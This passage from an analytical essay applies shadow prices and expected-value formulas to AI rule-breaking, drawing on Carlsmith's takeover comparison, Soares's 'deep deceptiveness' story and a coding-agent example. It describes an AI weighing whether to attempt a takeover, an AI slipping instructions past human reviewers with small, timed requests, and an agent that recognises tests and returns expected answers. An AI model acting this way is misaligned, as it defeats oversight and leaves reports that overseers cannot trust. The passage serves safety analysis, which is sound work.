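A large violation may also fail. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) considers an AI deciding whether to try to take over the world. The AI compares its best takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best plan that involves no takeover. His 2025 essay on when to worry about AI power-seeking extends the comparison to what he calls going rogue, which covers any attempt to gain power in harmful ways that the AI's developers didn't intend.

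Let B be the value to the AI of its best benign alternative, S the value of a successful takeover and F the value of a failed one. S already takes account of anything the AI dislikes doing along the way, such as lying. If p is its chance of success, a takeover attempt is worth more than the alternative when

pS + (1 − p)F > B.

With S = 100 and F = 0, an AI whose benign alternative is worth 20 has a reason to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 20%. If the alternative is worth 60, the chance must be above 60%. Suppose an upgrade raises the chance of success, p, from 30% to 50% and the value of the alternative, B, from 20 to 60. Before the upgrade, an attempt was worth 30, more than the alternative. Afterwards, it is worth 50, less than the alternative, so the AI no longer has a reason to try even though it is more likely to succeed.

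Carlsmith gives the example of an easily satisfied AI that wants to make a single paperclip. It might take over the world to make sure the paperclip exists, but only if the takeover carries almost no risk. Even a 1% chance that the attempt would get the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed makes the plan much less appealing. This resembles the bound for tasks with a top score, since an AI that is nearly certain to achieve its goal has little left to gain.

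Developers can try to raise B, for instance by paying AIs to cooperate. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calculates how much they would have to pay. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would have to be paid more than half of it to cooperate. For a very risk-averse AI with the same chance of takeover and the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01x) for x dollars, about $394 would be enough, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that people would pay. The sum is small because this AI values $394 almost as much as the universe. It is still an open question whether developers can train AIs to have such preferences.

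One commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 post expects misaligned AIs to value benign alternatives at "very close to zero", because their values would barely overlap with ours and we couldn't credibly promise them a share of the future. If B and F are both zero, any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. But failure might be worse for the AI than doing nothing. If F = −10, for example, it needs a chance of success above 9%.

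Matthew Barnett, quoted in another comment, gives a reason why B might be high even if an AI shares none of our values. An AI that wants paperclips could work and trade within the law, then buy a great many paperclips with what it earned, whereas war is expensive and might fail. This seems a good reply if AIs can own property and people keep their agreements with them, since otherwise the AI couldn't count on keeping its earnings.

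Carlsmith accepts that the comparison changes if an AI can take over very easily by many different routes. When p is close to 1, the AI can ignore the consequences of failure, so the benign alternative has to be worth about as much to it as a takeover. With many routes, the AI can probably also find one that avoids the things it dislikes doing. Offering it a larger reward may not help, because a dominant AI could get more of any reward by taking control itself. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, about rewarding cooperation in weaker AIs, before takeover is easy.

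### Does better reasoning make forbidden plans pay more?

Carlsmith cites Nate Soares's 2023 scenario of "deep deceptiveness" as an example of how an AI might get around a prohibition. In the scenario, an AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to drop any thought that looks like a step towards deception. The AI notices that long or unusual instructions lead to delays. The delays happen because human operators are reviewing the instructions, but the AI's training stops it from thinking about how to avoid review.

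The AI translates the problem into an abstract puzzle about a network and finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so smaller requests first. This gets the instructions past the operators without careful review. None of the steps looks deceptive, and the AI also uses each of them for ordinary work.

Soares says the details are unlikely, but he uses the story to illustrate a general point. Whether deceiving the operators would help the AI reach its goals is a fact about the world, and a better general reasoner is better at discovering and using such facts. Developers could train the AI not to combine its methods in new ways, but that would cripple it.

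This is a good argument that more forbidden gains will come within a capable agent's reach. For the shadow price to rise, though, those gains have to grow faster than the gains from permitted plans. In the earlier debugger example, the price was c − p, where c is the chance that cheating succeeds and p here is the chance that honest work does. Suppose better reasoning raises c from 0.7 to 0.9. The price rises from 0.2 to 0.3 if p goes from 0.5 to 0.6, but falls to 0.1 if p goes from 0.5 to 0.8. An AI that is better at finding ways around reviewers is probably better at designing experiments too, and we can't tell from Soares's argument which skill improves faster.

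The story's implications for w are more worrying. Avoiding review would have helped the AI from the start, but it began doing so only when it found a form of the plan that didn't trigger its trained aversion. For that plan w was effectively zero, so the AI would go ahead at any price above zero, and a lower price would help only if it fell to zero. That is close to one of the two solutions Soares mentions, building an AI whose goals deception really wouldn't serve. The other is to make sure that the AI never combines its methods in ways that exploit the benefits of deception. He thinks the second would take a much deeper understanding of the AI's thinking than the people proposing it expect.

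One reader replied that an AI with its own strong desire to be honest would also use its intelligence to look for subtle deception in its plans, and would be glad to catch it. Its w would then keep up with its capabilities. The reader acknowledged that training such a desire reliably is an open problem.

### How a loophole lowers the price

A falling shadow price can be a bad sign. A plan that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose counts as a within-limit option, so it can lower the price just as a real improvement would. The AI in Arbital's drug story used such a plan when it switched from heroin to cocaine.

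In the debugger example, the coding agent without the debugger passes 64% of the time when it may edit the tests in 10% of its runs, and its shadow price is 0.4. Suppose it then learns to write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, and this trick passes in 95% of runs. The trick's measured harm is zero because the rule covers only edits to the tests.

The table compares the trick with an honest tool that raises the pass rate of real work to 95%. In each case, the agent uses its full allowance for editing tests.

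| | Before | With the trick | With the honest tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 64% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Shadow price under the written rule | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of runs in which the agent cheats | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Shadow price if the rule covered both kinds of cheating | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

A tester who records only pass rates and edited files can't tell the trick from the honest tool. Both lower the shadow price by seven-eighths, but with the trick the agent cheats in every run. The two differ in the last row, where the rule covers both kinds of cheating. The trick would then be no better than editing the tests, so it would change neither V nor the price. But the tester has to know about the trick to calculate that row. A second set of tests that the agent never sees could reveal it.

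Even a record of violations could improve without the agent cheating any less. An agent with a w of 0.3 would at first edit the tests in every run, because the price of 0.4 is higher than its w. Once it has the trick, the price falls to 0.05, so it would stay within the written limit and record no violations while still cheating in every run.

Fuel-economy rules gave carmakers a loophole like this. The rules credited cars that could run on ethanol as well as petrol with far better mileage than they actually achieved, according to Anderson and Sallee's *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation*. A carmaker that can still build more of these cars will never pay more for a genuine improvement in mileage than the same credit costs through the loophole. The shadow price therefore can't exceed the cost of using the loophole, and the two are equal for a carmaker that uses both methods.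 On this basis, Anderson and Sallee estimate that a standard one mile per gallon stricter would have cost carmakers only $9 to $27 per vehicle in the years before 2011.

That is far below Jacobsen's estimates of up to $438, but the loophole doesn't explain the whole difference. Jacobsen attributes part of it to cheap petrol in the late 1990s, when buyers wanted larger cars and the standard was harder to meet. Anderson and Sallee's low shadow price shows that carmakers had little to gain from a looser standard, but not that their cars used as little fuel as the standard implied.

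Arbital points out that in noughts and crosses we could ban the centre square and be sure that no other square was equivalent, because there are only nine. Most real tasks are too complicated for that, so the article recommends that AIs choose only from approved kinds of plan. The coding agent's trick would then have counted as a violation from the start, and the shadow price would have stayed at 0.4. The drawback is that the honest tool would also have needed approval before the agent could use it.

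Carlsmith is more optimistic about bans if developers have good control over what an AI is unwilling to do. Broad prohibitions on lying, manipulating people and hacking might together block most routes to a takeover. They would still depend on the AI recognising a new plan as lying or hacking, and that recognition failed in Soares's story.

### Which number to use

The right number depends on what we want to know and on how the agent's cost of breaking the rule grows.

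| Question | What to look at |
|---|---|
| Will the agent go over a limit on average harm if each extra unit costs it w? | Whether the shadow price is above w |
| Will it break a limit on each act if each extra unit costs it w? | Whether the largest gain per unit, over every size of breach, is above w |
| Will it break the rule if every breach costs the same? | Whether the total cost of the constraint is above that cost |
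| Will it attempt a large violation that might fail? | Its chance of success, and the values of success, failure and the best permitted plan |
| How much performance does the rule cost? | The total cost of the constraint |
| Does the rule still prevent the harm it was meant to prevent? | A separate measure of that harm, since the price under the written rule can't answer this |
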